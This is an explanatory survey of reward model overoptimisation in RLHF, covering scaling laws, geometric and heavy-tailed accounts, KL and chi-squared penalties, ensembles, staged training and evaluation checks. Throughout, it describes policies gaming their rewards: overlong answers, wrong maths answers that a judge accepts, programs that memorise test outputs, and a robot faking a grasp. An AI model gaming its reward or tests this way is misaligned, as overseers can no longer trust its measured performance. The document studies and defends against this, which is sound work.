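The second derivative is −b/d, so this point is a maximum, and its height is b times d. The score returns to its starting value at d = exp(a/b), which is e times as far from the start and has about 7.4 times the KL divergence.

For example, if a = 0.3 and b = 0.1, the score peaks at 0.74 when d = e² ≈ 7.4, a divergence of 55 nats. The score is 0.58 at 10 nats, 0.50 at 200 nats and zero at 403 nats. If b is 0.08 instead, the score peaks at 1.25, at a divergence of 245 nats. A 20% error in b can therefore change the predicted stopping point more than fourfold, so the law is more useful for explaining a finished run than for deciding when to stop a new one.

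In these experiments a was nearly the same for reward models of all sizes, while b fell as the reward model grew. A larger policy gained less from training, but its score peaked at almost the same divergence as a smaller one's. The KL penalty acted like early stopping, since the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings. The formula fails very close to the start, where its slope is infinite.

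Random errors alone don't necessarily make the true reward fall. If the proxy is the true reward plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed, selecting for a higher proxy reward still raises the true reward on average, but by less than the proxy rises. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall to answers unlike those the reward model was trained on. For example, a reward model trained on data where longer answers are better may give high scores to answers that are far too long.

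Later work confirms the general shape but not the exact formula. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studies methods that train directly on preferences without a separate reward model, using GPT-4's judgements as the gold standard. The formula fits those results with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence, but a quadratic in d fits about as well. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports overoptimisation in training with and without a separate reward model, and in methods that only select among finished answers.

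The original experiments gave no clean rule for the effect of the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive one from a simple model in which the true rewards of answers are independent Gaussian draws with standard deviation σ. With M comparisons and a KL budget of K, the gain in true reward is at most

σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

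where p is the fraction of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The comparisons involve at most 2M answers, and the best of N Gaussian draws exceeds the mean by about σ√(2 log N). The budget K should therefore grow only with the logarithm of the amount of data. If p = 1, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the data limit by just 37%.

Aouad and colleagues tested how the peak gold score depends on M, using a 70-billion-parameter gold model. For their smallest proxy, √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak score and log M explained 99.0%, so the two are hard to tell apart. Growth in proportion to M or √M fitted much worse. They selected or reweighted answers from a fixed policy and did not train a new one.

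Their theory also suggests that scarce data alone isn't enough to cause a decline. They prove that the limit is nearly attainable with a proxy that scores each answer by its expected true reward given the data. Any policy's average reward under this proxy equals its average true reward, so one can't rise while the other falls. Real reward models don't compute this expectation exactly, and a policy can exploit their errors.

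### A geometric account

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) explain the rise and fall geometrically in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*. Goodhart's law is the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Like Neu and colleagues, they describe a policy by how often it takes each action in each state, so any reward is again a linear function of these frequencies. The possible sets of frequencies form a polytope, a shape with flat faces.

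Suppose there are two prompts with two possible answers each. Let x be the probability that the policy gives the answer with the higher proxy reward to the first prompt, and let y be the same probability for the second. Each policy is then a point in the unit square. Let the proxy be 2x + y and the true reward 2x − y, and start the policy at the centre, (0.5, 0.5), where the true reward is 0.5. Steepest ascent on the proxy moves in the direction (2, 1) until it reaches the edge of the square at (1, 0.75), where the true reward is 1.25. Since x can't rise any further, steepest ascent then raises y alone until it reaches (1, 1), and the true reward falls to 1.

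As long as the angle between the two rewards is below 90°, the true reward rises on the first stretch. In the example the angle is 53°. At each new face the search has to change direction, and the true reward may fall in the new direction.

If we know that the angle is at most θ, we can stop the search as soon as the proxy gains less than sin θ times its own length per unit of distance, because some possible true reward then starts to fall. The proxy (2, 1) has a length of 2.24, so for θ = 53° the threshold is 1.79. The proxy gains 2.24 per unit on the first stretch and 1 on the second, so this rule correctly stops at (1, 0.75). With an assumed bound of 20°, which is too low, the threshold would be 0.76, and the search would continue to the worse corner.

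In a large set of small simulated environments, Karwowski and colleagues saw the true reward fall in 19.3% of experiments. The stopping rule prevented every fall, but it lost an average of 10% to 44% of the reward, depending on the environment, because it has to guard against every true reward within the angle, including many that would have kept rising. The rule also needs a bound on the angle, which could come from a source such as expert judgements of a sample of behaviour. For a language model, the polytope has too many dimensions to compute with, so the result is more useful as an explanation than as a procedure.

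### Errors with heavy tails

The KL penalty is the usual protection against a flawed reward model. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that it can fail completely when the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning very large errors are rare but not exponentially rare.

Suppose the chance that an answer's error exceeds t is 1/t². An error above 1,000 then has a probability of one in a million. A policy that raises this probability to 1%, and otherwise behaves like the reference policy, gains about 20 points of proxy reward on average with a divergence of only 0.08 nats. A policy that instead produces errors above a million once in 100,000 answers gains the same amount with a divergence of about 0.00015 nats. By contrast, if the chance of an error above t is e^(−t), producing errors above 1,000 in 1% of answers requires a divergence of almost 10 nats.

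So with heavy-tailed errors, some policies have an arbitrarily high proxy reward while barely diverging from the reference policy, and their true reward is about the same as the reference policy's. The formula for the optimal policy also breaks down, because the normalising constant Z is infinite. Texts of limited length can't have infinitely large rewards, so in practice the result applies to errors that look heavy-tailed over the range that matters.

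Kwa and colleagues also prove that lowering β makes the optimal policy's true reward grow without limit if the errors are light-tailed and independent of the true reward, and the true reward is light-tailed but unbounded above. The reward models they sampled looked light-tailed. Independence is more doubtful, because reward models tend to make systematic errors about features such as length. In the three-answer example, none of the errors are large, but they depend on quality, and lowering β still leads to the worst answer. The negative result is also limited, because it shows that bad policies exist but not that training finds them.

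### Penalising rare answers more heavily

Laidlaw and colleagues replace the KL divergence with the χ² divergence, which for a single prompt is

χ² = Σ π(y)²/π_ref(y) − 1

It penalizes a policy far more for making a rare answer common. In the heavy-tailed example, it is about 100 for both exploiting policies, whose KL divergences are close to zero.

They assume that the proxy and the true reward have a positive correlation r under the reference policy. If we rescale both rewards to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under that policy, the proxy equals r times the true reward plus √(1 − r²) times a remainder that is uncorrelated with it. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, no new policy can raise the average remainder by more than √χ². Therefore

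true gain ≥ (proxy gain − √((1 − r²)χ²)) / r

with both gains in standard deviations. In the three-answer example, this guarantees an average quality of at least 0.80 for the policy at β = 0.09, and the actual value is 0.82. For the policy at β = 0.02 it guarantees only 0.44, which is below the reference policy's 0.74 and so gives no assurance of an improvement.

The correlation gives more weight to answers that the reference policy produces often, unlike the geometric angle. In the same example, the correlation between the proxy and true quality is 0.82, but the angle between them is 104° because it gives the rare third answer as much weight as the common ones.

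The bound holds for any policy that gives only answers possible under the reference policy. But a developer has to know r to use it, and estimating r requires true rewards for a sample of answers. There may also be no policy that makes the right-hand side positive. In Laidlaw and colleagues' RLHF experiment, the best χ² penalty reached a median true reward of 16.94, compared with 16.81 for the best KL penalty, 16.37 for the reference policy and 9.16 without a penalty. Using a penalty mattered much more than the choice between them. The "true" reward was a larger reward model, and Laidlaw and colleagues did not train a policy on it because they found that enough optimisation could exploit it too.

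### Making the proxy harder to exploit

Another approach is to train several reward models and distrust answers on which they disagree. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five on the same data with different random seeds. They scored each answer by either the lowest of the five scores or the average minus a penalty for disagreement. When they selected the best of up to 12,500 answers, they saw no overoptimisation with either method. With reinforcement learning, they still needed a KL penalty, but a weight of 0.01 was enough, whereas a single reward model needed 0.2, which clearly reduced performance. The lowest score is safe only if at least one model doesn't overrate the answer. Five models trained on the same comparisons may all overrate long or flattering answers, in which case their scores won't disagree.

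Gradient regularisation, which penalises large gradients during training, relies on the shape of the reward instead. Ackermann and colleagues argue that if the true reward changes only gradually between similar answers, a sharp peak in the proxy must be an error. Gaussian smoothing also favours wide optima over narrow ones, which is a defect when the narrow optimum is the right answer but an advantage if narrow peaks are mostly errors. In one of their experiments, a small model was trained on mathematics using the verdicts of a larger model that had access to the correct answers. Without regularisation, the small model learned to produce wrong answers that the larger model accepted, and its true accuracy collapsed. Gradient regularisation prevented this. However, the theory assumes continuous actions rather than text, and it doesn't rule out broad regions where the proxy is wrong, which could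 include a general preference for longer answers.

A developer can also monitor another measure of quality and stop training when it falls. *EvalStop* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) proposes a scheduler that does this automatically for many training runs on shared hardware. In simulation, 98% of the runs it flagged were exploiting the reward, and it caught 99% of such runs. Simpler rules based on training loss or a fixed stopping point either raised many false alarms or missed over half the cases. Because the runs were simulated, these figures don't show how reliably real evaluation scores reveal the problem.

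Checkable rewards, such as unit tests for programs, avoid the learned reward model but can still be proxies. The faithful objective is a program that works on every input, and the tests cover only some of them. A program that fails on 1% of inputs passes 20 random tests 82% of the time. A program that stores the expected outputs of a fixed set of tests always passes them. Changing the tests makes storing outputs useless, but the new tests can still miss rare errors.

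### Limiting the time on a learned reward

If a developer can't remove the flaws in a reward, the remaining option is to use it briefly. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek's paper on its reasoning model R1, describes a second stage of reinforcement learning with 1,700 steps. DeepSeek used rule-based rewards for mathematics, code and logic, and added general instructions with preference-based rewards only in the last 400 steps. DeepSeek explains that more steps with the learned preference reward may lead to reward hacking, and supports this with a graph in which the reward rises while performance on Codeforces programming problems falls.

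The learned reward for helpfulness also reflected human judgement only indirectly, because another DeepSeek model had chosen the better answer in each of its 66,000 training pairs. The KL penalty offered little protection, since its weight in the first stage was only 0.001 and DeepSeek replaced the reference policy every 400 steps.

The graph is good evidence that the learned reward was exploitable, but the paper doesn't compare different lengths for the last phase, so it doesn't show that 400 steps was the best choice. The schedule also doesn't anneal towards a more faithful objective. For problems with checkable answers, it moves away from one by adding a less reliable signal at the end.

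*Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar order for an openly documented Amazon model. The developers used eight stages, with rewards that are hard to exploit mostly first and RLHF last, so that training spends less time on an exploitable reward. They point out that this order doesn't protect earlier gains, since every stage changes the same parameters. For example, the score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software engineering, rose from 65.6 to 67.8 in the stage that targeted it but was back at 65.6 in the final model. The RLHF stage raised the win rate on a creative-writing test from 38.6% to 53.0%. As with R1, the order wasn't compared with its reverse.

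### Checking the final policy

In robust estimation, the true cost function has a formula, so a certificate can prove that an answer is optimal. Without a formula for the faithful objective in RLHF, developers have to rely on weaker checks.

The most direct check is to ask people to judge answers that played no part in training. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, recommends this along with adversarial prompts, safety tests and calibration checks. With 400 comparisons, a win rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 5 percentage points, small enough to detect a large decline in quality. But if one answer in 1,000 is seriously harmful, a random sample of 400 has a 67% chance of containing none. Finding no failures in 3,000 random answers would show with 95% confidence that the rate is below about one in 1,000. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues,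 2026) argues that averages can also hide rare failures. It constrains the whole distribution of harm instead of the mean, but it measures harm with a learned model, which may itself have errors.

People's judgements are also a proxy for the faithful objective. Coste and colleagues note that annotators typically agree with one another only 60–75% of the time. Gao and colleagues mention a robot hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it was grasping a ball. Adding more judges of the same kind won't necessarily catch an answer that only looks right.

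A stronger model can judge far more answers than people can, and developers can use its scores to detect when a policy has exploited a smaller reward model. They have to keep the judge out of training, and they shouldn't use the same judgements both to choose the best checkpoint and to report its quality. Even then, the judge may share errors with the reward model, especially if one was trained on the other's judgements or both started from the same pretrained model. Tasks whose answers can be checked without either model help here, as the Codeforces problems did for R1.

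To find out whether the earlier stages helped, a developer can compare the staged policy with one trained on the last reward alone for the same total number of steps. If both runs use the same fixed reference policy and the same β, this comparison can prove that the staged run failed to reach the optimum. A policy's objective value falls short of the maximum by β times its KL divergence from the optimal policy. So if the comparison run's value is higher by Δ, the staged policy must be at least Δ/β nats from the optimum. With β = 0.05 and a difference of 0.1, that is 2 nats. If the values are equal, the comparison can't show whether the staged run reached the optimum, since both runs may have fallen short by the same amount.

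This comparison requires a second full training run, and it can't reveal errors in the last reward if that same reward is used to score the policies. People or an independent judge therefore need to compare the two policies as well. If the staged policy scores higher on the last reward but they prefer the other policy, the staged policy has probably exploited that reward more.
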